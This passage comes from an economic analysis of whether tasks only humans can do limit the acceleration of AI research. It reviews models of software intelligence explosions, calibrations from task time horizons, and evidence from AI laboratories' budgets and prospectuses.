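The proof holds only if machine productivity grows without limit on every task as data accumulate. In this model, people keep a task only because they can still do it more cheaply than machines. But many laboratory tasks are human-only because AI can't do them at any price. The proof fails if more examples of good research judgement do not eventually give AI good judgement. Data on judgement are also slow to collect, since a laboratory may not know for months whether a research direction was good.

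Even where the argument holds, the last part of the transition is slow. If capital is fixed and data do not carry over between tasks, the human share of tasks eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time and η measures how strongly data improve productivity. With η at 0.2, the value Farboodi and colleagues use in their simulations, the human share halves each time the elapsed time grows 16-fold. If it reached 10 percent after ten years, it would reach 5 percent after 160 years.

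Farboodi and colleagues also consider data that carry over from one task to another, as when training on code improves a model's reasoning. If such links connect all the tasks, machines eventually take over almost all of them whatever the value of σ, and if output also pays for more capital, growth explodes in finite time. Automation can still be uneven for a long time, with a closely connected group of tasks automated early and the rest waiting for useful data. In AI research, coding and mathematics might form such a group, while choosing what to study stays outside it. The result is therefore a strong objection to the claim that the human share must rise towards 100 percent, but a weak objection to the claim that people could limit research for many years.

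### Large gains behind slow growth

A different objection is that slow growth may not matter much because, as Coey argues, it can hide large real gains. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), he attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to the weight economists give to bottlenecks.

Coey argues that slow growth, added up year by year, measures how much richer people have become only if they divide their spending in the same proportions whatever their income. Coey adds that statisticians miss many quality improvements and new products. Modest changes in the growth rate also make a large difference over time. Benjamin Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would make living standards about 50 times as high after 150 years. At 1.8 percent, they would be about 15 times as high.

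Coey's main point does not apply to research with a single output. In an economy, people value code as well as houses, so cheap code makes them better off even if it no longer adds to measured growth. A laboratory that wants a better training method does not value code for its own sake. If it has a hundred times as much code but the same number of useful results, the growth rate of research output does not understate its gain.

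In a laboratory with several goals, spare AI labour might do little for the next training method but a lot for a product or for another line of research with fewer human-only tasks. An index of progress in training methods alone would exclude those gains.

Coey also argues that substitution changes in response to incentives. When one input becomes the bottleneck, people have more reason to invent a replacement for it. Baumol's own example shows this, since, as he acknowledged, recordings became a close substitute for live concerts. In a laboratory, such replacements could raise σ by making automated work a better replacement for human work, or raise α by teaching AI the human-only tasks.

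The incentive to automate more tasks can be very large. In the earlier example of a laboratory with AI labour of 100, widening automation from 50 to 60 percent of tasks raised output by about half. Moving half of that AI labour from ordinary research to learning the new tasks would reduce output by only about 1 percent while it learned. Researchers would also have to spend some of their own time showing the AI what good work looks like and checking whether it had learned.

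## Whether AI progress can accelerate with a fixed number of researchers

When AI takes over more of a laboratory's research tasks, the laboratory can do more research and use it to build better AI. That AI may then take over more tasks and do its existing ones more efficiently. If this loop is strong enough, AI progress keeps speeding up even if the laboratory adds no chips or researchers. This is called a software intelligence explosion. Tasks that only humans can do could prevent it by holding back the research that each improvement requires.

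### The feedback loop

The full version of Tadepalli's model adds this loop to the formula for research output R. The level of AI technology, A, rises at the rate

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The parameter λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much research. The parameter β is positive and represents diminishing returns. AI laboratories have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. The equation is the one Aghion and colleagues used for ideas, with φ equal to 1−β and an allowance for duplication.

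Dividing by A gives the growth rate of AI technology, δR^λ/A^β. This rate rises only if R^λ grows faster than A^β, so research output must grow fast enough to outweigh both duplicated work and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

Better technology helps research in two ways:

1−α = A^(−μ)

X = cZA^η

Z is the laboratory's fixed inference compute, and c is a constant. When A rises by 1 percent, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent, and the same compute supplies η percent more AI labour. Tadepalli calls the first effect an improvement in capability and the second an improvement in efficiency, which includes better work on tasks that AI could already do.

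### Two conditions for acceleration

Two limits on research output, the total supply of labour (L + X) and the human ceiling, now both rise with AI technology. The ceiling equals L × A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, output therefore grows as fast as AI labour or as fast as the ceiling, whichever is slower. For progress to keep accelerating, both have to grow fast enough to overcome diminishing returns:

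efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns measure how many times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, and capability returns measure how many times the ceiling doubles. If returns are exactly 1, each doubling of research leads to just one more, and AI technology grows at a steady rate. If returns are below 1, progress slows down.

The capability condition is the one that concerns Baumol's cost disease. If it fails, the human-only tasks do not shrink fast enough and eventually determine the pace of research, however cheap AI labour becomes. A low σ makes the condition harder to meet.

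The efficiency condition can fail even if AI takes over tasks very quickly, because a laboratory with a fixed amount of AI labour then has to spread it over more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers.

The table shows four invented cases. In each, σ is 0.5 and λ and β are both 1, so research output must double every time AI technology doubles to keep the growth rate steady. The middle columns show the long-run effect of one doubling of AI technology.

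| Case | AI labour | Human ceiling | Research output | Growth rate of AI technology | Human cost share approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow automation (η = 1.5, μ = 0.25) | × 2.8 | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | falls 29% | 100% |
| Slow efficiency gains (η = 0.5, μ = 1) | × 1.4 | × 4 | × 1.4 | falls 29% | 0% |
| Fast automation, moderate efficiency gains (η = 1.5, μ = 1) | × 2.8 | × 4 | × 2.8 | rises 41% | 0% |
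| Moderate automation, fast efficiency gains (η = 2, μ = 0.75) | × 4 | × 2.8 | × 2.8 | rises 41% | 100% |

The human cost share approaches 100 percent whenever capability returns are lower than efficiency returns, but progress can still accelerate, as in the last row.

### Estimating diminishing returns

AI technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ or β separately. But if AI technology has grown at a steady rate, growth in research input must have exactly offset diminishing returns. Efficiency returns then equal the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Capability returns equal the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by (1−σ) times the growth rate of research input.

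Tadepalli measures research input by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, and efficiency by a weighted average of four estimates. The most relevant estimate is based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After correcting for cheaper hardware, it implies that the same compute does 3.2 times as much work each year, but it covers only openly available models over a short period. The weighted average is a 2.5-fold improvement each year, only slightly faster than the growth in staff, so efficiency returns are 1.07.

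This figure could easily be wrong by enough to matter. One of the four estimates counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training, and puts the gain at just 2.6-fold over eleven years. Efficiency returns would be about 0.1 based on that estimate alone and about 1.4 based on the price estimate alone. Tadepalli also notes that the staff and price data cover different periods.

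Other studies have estimated a single return to research on AI software for the case where AI could do all of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. An estimate from computer chess is lower, at 0.83, and with that return progress would slow down. All these figures correspond to efficiency returns. They can't show whether human-only tasks would prevent acceleration, because the studies assume that no such tasks remain.

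### From task lengths to the automated share

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human-only share is shrinking. No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals.

Tadepalli instead uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 131 days from 2023 onwards.

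Converting the time horizon into an automated share requires the strong assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The human-only share is then the fraction of working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon. Using a 50 percent success rate matters less than it might seem, because horizons at 80 percent success are shorter but have grown equally fast.

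Tadepalli also assumes that the hours in long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of task length reduces the remaining hours by the same proportion. If h is the horizon and h₀ is the length at which this pattern starts, then

1−α = (share of hours in tasks longer than h₀) × (h/h₀)^(−k)

The tail index k measures how rare long tasks are. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.31. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. At 0.52, the bottom of the range, each doubling automates about 30 percent.

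In METR's sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74 percent of the hours. The table starts from that figure and shows how much work would remain for people under the formula as the horizon lengthens.

| Time horizon | Human-only share, k = 1.31 | Human-only share, k = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 74% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 52% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 36% |
| 40 hours | 4% | 22% |
| 160 hours | 0.6% | 11% |

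Part of the growth in horizons comes from larger training runs, and a laboratory with fixed compute could not keep increasing the size of its runs. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software and counts only that part. The horizon then doubles about every 285 days instead of every 131, and at the central tail index the human-only share still falls by about 69 percent a year.

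### What the calibration finds

The table lists the inputs. Growth rates are continuous annual rates, so 0.69 would mean doubling each year. The last column shows how much of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs would disappear if we learned only that input's exact value.

| Input | Central value | Range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
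| Growth in research input | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | about 0% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Tail index (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

At the central values, capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, and efficiency returns are 1.07. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from these ranges. The 95 percent intervals were 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns, so neither is certain to exceed the threshold.

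Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and the ranges are meant to span the published evidence. At the central values, a 6 percent reduction in efficiency returns would rule out an explosion.

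A more robust result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws. In those draws, the slow growth of AI labour limits research in the long run, and the human share of spending on researchers and AI labour falls towards zero. So in this model, human-only tasks are usually not what stops AI progress from accelerating.

The result applies to the long run. High capability returns mean that the limit human researchers place on the pace of progress would rise quickly, but a laboratory whose AI can do half the tasks may still be close to that limit today.

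### How far the result depends on a few long tasks

The estimate of k comes from 96 tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems already complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. The sample therefore provides little or no information about the longer tasks that would matter next.

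The result also depends on the minimum task length used in the fit. Fitting the tail to tasks longer than four hours gives a k of 1.31, but lowering the cutoff to two hours gives 0.73, and lowering it to one hour gives 0.52. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its suite take eight hours or more, but Tadepalli could use measured times for only five of them. Leaving out most of the long tasks probably makes them look rarer than they are, which would make k too high.

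The next table gives the results of Tadepalli's formula for different values of σ and k, with the other inputs at their central values. Only the 3.45 comes from the paper, and the other figures were calculated for this report.

| σ | Capability returns, k = 1.31 | Capability returns, k = 0.73 | Capability returns, k = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 1.93 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
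| 0.5 | 2.70 | 1.51 | 1.07 |
| 0.61 | 3.45 | 1.93 | 1.38 |
| 0.83 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Capability returns stay above 1 at the central tail index even if the tasks are perfect complements (σ = 0), but they fall well below 1 if the tail index is also low. With a k of 0.52, the capability condition holds only if σ is above about 0.46, and human-only tasks become the tighter limit if σ is below about 0.5. A σ of about 0.5 is close to the values economists borrow from studies of capital and labour, so human-only tasks could prevent acceleration without an extreme assumption about σ.

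This also qualifies the finding that σ accounts for only 2 percent of the uncertainty. That figure measures how much learning σ alone would reduce the uncertainty. Learning σ would reduce it much more if we already knew that long tasks were common.

More fundamentally, a task's length may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context, and METR says they differ systematically from real work. An experienced researcher might take only ten minutes to decide to abandon a line of research. If AI can't make such decisions well, humans will still have to make them, however long its time horizon becomes.

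If these short judgements make up 5 percent of the work and AI never learns to make them, the capability condition fails because the human-only share stops shrinking. But with the other 95 percent automated, the human ceiling is 20 times the output of the same researchers without AI if σ is 0, 400 times if σ is 0.5, and about 2,200 times if σ is 0.61. A permanent human-only remainder would rule out endless acceleration in every case, but it would be a serious obstacle in practice only if σ is low.

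### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli's model doesn't include compute for experiments, so a lack of experiments could still limit progress even when both conditions are met. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this is mixed. They note that researchers already make some predictions from very small training runs and might learn to make better ones.

Tadepalli tests a related change in how to measure past research. Counting experiment compute as a research input raises the growth of research input from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, because laboratories' spending on compute has grown faster than their staff. With the other parameters at their central values, the returns for efficiency fall to 0.8 and those for capability to about 2.6. On this measure, past progress took more research than the staff figures imply, so an explosion is less likely, though efficiency is still the harder condition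 to meet.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. If AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at one task, and the other tasks would limit the benefit. The model therefore excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. It also excludes the case where AI does every task, since 1−α shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If AI did take over all research, the capability condition would no longer matter, and whether progress accelerated would depend on the return on the AI's own research.

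### Limits on the speed of the loop

In Tadepalli's model, AI technology becomes infinite at a finite date whenever both conditions hold. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this depends on the form of the equation. If technology A improves at the rate f(A), it takes time dA/f(A) to rise by a small amount dA. Adding up these times from today's level to infinity gives a finite total if f(A) is A^1.1, but an infinite one if f(A) is A log A. In the second case, technology eventually outgrows any exponential but remains finite at every date.

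Ord's more practical point is that growth can become infinite by a certain date only if the time from one generation of AI to the next shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles the AI's ability, the next multiplies it by 4, the next by 8, and so on. After two years, ability has risen almost 70-billion-fold but is still finite.

Training runs are an obstacle because they can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Laboratories might get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. It's unclear how much either method could help.

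Human-only tasks can also set a minimum time per generation of AI. If a person needs a day to decide whether to train the next model, each generation takes at least a day, even if that decision is a tiny part of the total work. Tadepalli's formula leaves out this limit because it includes the amount of work on each task but not the order in which the tasks have to happen. Progress could still be very fast, but the delay would eventually limit how often the laboratory could improve its AI.

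### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three responses exceeds 1:

(efficiency of algorithms gained from research) × (capability gained from more efficient algorithms) × (research effort gained from more capability)

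A shortage of researchers weakens the last of these, because human-only tasks limit what a more capable model can add.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past growth rates that doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of algorithms. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capability index. To keep the feedback loop going, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent.

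Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. An average of 15 percent per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, especially since they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

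Their threshold is about as uncertain as the comparison. It is based on a return to research of exactly 1. At a return of 1.9, the top of the range Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent per point, and a real fourfold gain would exceed it. At 0.83, the return in computer chess, it would rise to about 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the contribution of each point to increase, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

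This doesn't contradict Tadepalli's high capability returns. Doubling AI labour adds little to research output when AI does only a small share of a laboratory's work. For example, if AI labour is equivalent to a tenth of the human staff, doubling it raises output by at most 9 percent. The loop could therefore be weak today and become much stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues also link the strength of the loop to shares of research spending. In one version of their model, each index point raises research effort by a percentage equal to inference compute's share of that spending multiplied by roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, inference compute would have to make up about half of research spending for the loop to reach the 15 percent threshold. If cost disease raises the human share, inference's share falls and the loop weakens. This version leaves out the gain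 from tasks newly automated by a better model, which is the effect that could offset cost disease.

### Whether more AI labour is useful

A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe casts doubt on Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the usual limit. METR let AI agents spend increasing amounts on the nanoGPT speedrun. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, and its returns diminished more slowly.

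If agents soon exhaust the improvements within their reach, as in the apple-picking model, making them cheaper will not help much. The laboratory then needs more capable agents, which in Tadepalli's terms is closer to a gain in capability than in efficiency. But the curve for agents comes from a single run on one heavily optimised program, so it shows that this limit exists in one kind of research but not how common it is.

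Progress might also accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training a model involves two necessary processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the compute, then even reducing one process's compute to almost nothing would only double overall efficiency, because the other would still need as much as before. The process AI can't improve resembles a human-only task, but it is a component of the AI system, and people can work on it only at their usual speed.

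### When technologies speed one another up

A laboratory may have the same number of researchers while its compute keeps growing. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, study an economy in which progress in one technology can speed up progress in others. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers.

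Their condition for acceleration covers all the loops together. With two technologies, suppose that 1 percent better software raises the rate of software improvement by 0.8 percent, and 1 percent better hardware raises the rate of hardware improvement by 0.7 percent. These effects are 0.2 and 0.3 short of the 1 percent each loop would need to accelerate alone. The two can still accelerate together if the product of the cross-effects (of software on hardware improvement, and of hardware on software improvement) exceeds 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. Cross-effects of 0.3 in each direction would be enough, since their product is 0.09, but cross-effects of 0.2 would not, since their product is 0.04.

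Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, report that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. This agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition, since in both models people stop limiting progress if their share of the work shrinks quickly enough. The result is theoretical, and Chan and colleagues say that data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much they would constrain progress. Hardware feedback loops are also slower than software ones, because building factories and making chips takes years.

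Growing compute raises the human cost share by adding AI labour, but lowers it by lengthening time horizons, which shrinks the human-only share of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's inference compute grew at that rate and AI efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year, its AI labour would grow about eightfold a year. At a σ of 0.61, the human-only share of tasks would then have to shrink 2.3-fold a year to keep the human cost share from rising. METR's full horizon trend and the central tail index imply that it shrinks about 12-fold a year. With σ at 0 and a tail index of 0.52, it would have to shrink eightfold but would shrink only 2.7-fold, so researchers would account for a growing share of the cost.

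## What laboratory budgets show about the human share

If Baumol's cost disease is affecting AI research, laboratories' spending should show signs of it. The few public figures mostly measure a different human share from the one in Baumol's argument.

### Two human shares

Let W be a laboratory's spending on researchers, I its spending on inference compute for AI labour, and E its spending on experiment compute. The human share of labour cost is W/(W + I), and the human share of all research cost is W/(W + I + E).

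Baumol's argument predicts that the human share of labour cost will rise, provided that human and automated tasks are complements, AI labour has already taken over the tasks it can do, and AI does not learn new tasks too quickly. The argument does not predict the human share of all research cost, which also depends on how well labour and experiments substitute for each other.

The human share of labour cost and the human share of all research cost can move in opposite directions. Suppose a laboratory spends 50 on researchers, 10 on AI labour and 40 on experiments. AI labour then gets so cheap that the laboratory spends only 5 on it, while spending on researchers stays at 50 and spending on experiments rises to 95. The human share of labour cost rises from 83 to 91 percent, but the human share of all research cost falls from 50 to 33 percent.

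Company accounts usually combine I, E and the cost of training released models in one figure for R&D compute. They can therefore give a rough idea of the human share of all research cost, but not of the human share of labour cost.

### Staff and compute costs in 2024 and 2025

The oldest figure Cunningham and colleagues report is a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and others at Epoch AI that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. AI did little research work at the time, so people accounted for nearly all of the labour cost but only about a third of the total.

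Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion running models for customers. The estimate comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the end of the year. For the research part of this compute, press reports gave a figure of $1 billion after OpenAI had spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, and so arrived at $2 billion. There is no matching figure for staff costs.

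Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had to publish both figures when they went public in January 2026. The table uses Epoch AI's summary of their prospectuses.

| Company and period | Staff cost | R&D compute | Staff share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | 28% |

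These shares overstate the human share of research spending because they count all staff, not just researchers, but they also understate it because R&D compute includes the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Without the final runs, the staff share is about 30 percent at both MiniMax and Z.ai.

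The compute figures are also less reliable than they look. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's table has almost the same amount for the last nine of those months. For Z.ai, they give $216 million for the twelve months to June 2025. If Z.ai spent $183 million of that in the last six months, it spent only $33 million in the first six, which would mean a very sharp increase. If both companies instead spent evenly over their twelve months, the staff shares in the table would be 31 percent for MiniMax and 40 percent for Z.ai. Z.ai's figure also excludes the cost of computers the company owns, though Denain and Wu think it mostly rents them.

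Because the range of 25 to 40 percent includes Cottier's estimate of a third, it doesn't show whether the human share rose or fell. The estimates also cover different companies. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, and so may need fewer experiments. That would raise its human share, but they find the evidence inconclusive.

### What Z.ai's accounts leave open

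Accounts like Z.ai's reveal little about the human share of labour cost, because nobody outside the company knows how much of its R&D compute went to AI labour. The table keeps the $72 million for staff and the $183 million for R&D compute fixed, and varies the part of that compute that went to AI labour.

| AI labour's part of R&D compute | Human share of labour cost | Human share of staff and R&D compute |
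|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 28% |
| 1% | 97.5% | 28% |
| 10% | 80% | 28% |
| 50% | 44% | 28% |

The last column never changes, because a laboratory that moves chips from experiments to AI researchers spends the same amount on compute. The published accounts would therefore look identical whether the share Baumol's argument is about were 44 percent or nearly 100 percent, and it could be either.

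### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. The table combines figures from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* with full-year 2025 revenue and operating loss from Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Total operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
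|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.2 | 4.6 | 16.3 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | over 8 | 0.7 |
| Operating costs | 3.3 | over 12.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.3 | 7.3 | almost 9 |
| All other costs | 1.0 | over 5.3 | about 8 |
| Compute's share of operating costs | 70% | under 58% | 53% |

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute roughly quadrupled, while its other costs grew about eightfold. Those other costs include staff pay, so the human share may have risen. But they also include expenses unrelated to staff, and the compute figure covers serving customers as well as research. Revenue grew almost fourteenfold, so Anthropic may have spent much of the extra money on selling and running its models.

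The prospectus also shows that outside estimates can be far off. Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else in 2025. Its total for compute was close to the published figure, but its estimate for staff and everything else was little more than half the published amount. Part of the gap may be due to depreciation, which Epoch AI's measure of losses excludes. Epoch AI's figures imply that staff made up at most 41 percent of the combined cost of staff and R&D compute. Using the prospectus's higher figure for staff and everything else raises that limit to about 56 percent.

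*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If they cost an average of $500,000 a year each, 5,300 people would cost $1.3 billion in half a year, or 13 percent of the combined bill for staff and compute in the first half of 2026. At $2 million each, they would cost $5.3 billion, or 37 percent.

### The hundredfold rise in research inference

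The best clue about spending on AI labour comes from *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a new family of models. Over the previous six months, the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold.

OpenAI did not give the starting level, but the share must have started at 1 percent or less, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. If it started at 0.1 percent, it reached 10 percent, and if at 0.01 percent, only 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think spending on research inference is probably still low compared with spending on staff or experiments.

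Even without the starting level, it is fairly clear that the human share of labour cost fell, whereas Baumol's argument predicts a rise. OpenAI's staff cost cannot have grown anywhere near 100-fold in six months, so only an enormous drop in its total research compute could have kept the share from falling.

This doesn't refute the argument. The human share would fall if AI labour were still taking over tasks it can already do, if AI were learning new tasks quickly, or if human and automated tasks were good substitutes (σ above 1). The hundredfold rise does not show which of these is happening.

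A small share of research compute can still be a lot of money. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If research takes the same fraction as in 2024, OpenAI will spend about $37 billion on research compute. Ten percent of that would be $3.7 billion, enough to pay 3,700 people a million dollars each.

OpenAI also reports that its internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), grew only about 22-fold over the same six months. It doesn't explain the difference. Newer models may need more compute per token, or the two figures may cover different teams and uses. OpenAI warns that these figures measure adoption and not, by themselves, research progress.

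### Why nobody knows the inference share

Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on research inference as a share of research spending and found none. One reason is that company accounts record compute for customers as a cost of sales and compute for developing models as R&D. The "inference compute" in Epoch AI's summary, such as MiniMax's $38 million, is the cost of serving customers, not of AI labour in research. Within the R&D budget, the same chips might run experiments at one time and coding agents at another, so the total doesn't show how much was spent on research inference.

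Even a laboratory with perfect records would have to decide which uses of inference to count as AI labour. Generating synthetic training data involves running a trained model, and so does reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Neither is AI labour in the sense of doing a researcher's work. On the other hand, OpenAI's figure covers only coding, so it may omit the use of models to propose experiments or interpret results.

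Estimates of how fast research effort is growing depend heavily on the missing number. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this growth by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. Suppose inference went from 0.1 to 10 percent of research spending in six months, with total spending and compute prices unchanged. Under their method, the extra inference would raise research effort by about 10 percent, before counting any benefit from better models. If inference went from 0.01 to 1 percent, the same hundredfold rise would add only about 1 percent.

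They ask laboratories to publish their spending over time on inference for different kinds of work. They also ask for staff figures that separate researchers from engineers and senior from junior staff, since total headcount may not track the number of researchers.

### Higher pay with a lower staff share

The clearest evidence supports the part of Baumol's argument about relative cost. In Whitfill and Wu's data, which end in 2024, the price of compute falls sharply relative to pay at AI laboratories, so the pay for an hour of a researcher's time would buy more and more computation.

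Staff's share of costs still fell in the same data, because laboratories bought so much more compute. This fall is less certain than the change in prices, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume how much compute went to research.

Their pay figures may also miss recent increases. Where they had no financial statements, they used salaries for mid-level research scientists and assumed that salary was always 40 percent of total pay. If laboratories have increased share grants faster than salaries, actual pay has risen more than the series shows. The company figures above for 2025 and 2026 cannot extend the series because they do not separate researchers' pay from other staff's.

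Pay can rise while the staff share falls, because the share also depends on the number of staff and on spending on compute. Suppose a laboratory starts with Z.ai's costs of 72 for staff and 183 for R&D compute. Over the next year, pay rises 20 percent, the number of staff doubles and spending on compute triples. Staff now cost 173 and compute costs 549, so the staff share falls from 28 to 24 percent.

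Suppose AI labour also rises from 0.1 to 10 percent of compute. The laboratory then spends 55 on it instead of 0.2, and the human share of labour cost falls from 99.7 to 76 percent. Both human shares have fallen even though pay has risen.

The growth rates in this example are close to real ones. OpenAI plans to triple its spending on compute in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Small differences within that range determine whether the staff share rises or falls. If the laboratory in the example had increased its staff 2.5-fold instead of twofold, staff cost would have tripled along with compute spending, and the staff share would have stayed at 28 percent.

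### Cost shares and scarce researcher time

If a laboratory has chosen the cheapest mix of staff and compute, a staff share of 28 percent means that 1 percent more staff would raise research effort by about 0.28 percent, while 1 percent more compute would raise it by about 0.72 percent. Taken at face value, the Chinese accounts suggest that both companies would gain more from increasing compute than from increasing staff by the same percentage.

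Long contracts weaken that inference. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of these deals. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of just under $18 billion in the first half of 2026. A company with such commitments cannot quickly shift spending from compute to staff, so its budget partly reflects what it expected to need when it signed. If its researchers cannot make good use of all that compute, the human share of spending will be low even though researcher time is the scarce input.

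Staff totals can mislead in the other direction because they include people who do no research. Hiring a thousand salespeople raises a laboratory's staff share without adding any researcher time.

High pay doesn't prove that human researchers limit progress either. A laboratory might pay a lot for a researcher who makes better use of its experiment compute, even if AI could do much of that person's other work. Competition for a few famous researchers could also raise average pay even if most of the staff were easy to replace.

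Detecting cost disease would require several years of figures from one laboratory for researchers' pay, spending on AI labour and the price of that labour. The sign would be a fall in the price of AI labour that leads the laboratory to spend less on it relative to researchers. OpenAI's hundredfold rise suggests that spending on AI labour was still growing much faster than spending on people in the first half of 2026.

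## How much partial automation has sped up research so far

The second half of the argument from Baumol is that human work sets the pace of research. Budgets can't show whether this is true. If it is, laboratories should see very large gains on the tasks AI has taken over and much smaller gains in research as a whole, which is roughly what they reported in 2026. Other causes could produce the same pattern, though. The figures are also hard to compare because each company publishes different statistics about its own acceleration, as Tadepalli observes.

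### Code written by AI

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's June 2026 essay. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company counted only the lines it could trace to Claude. It thinks this undercounts Claude's work because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other programs rather than people.

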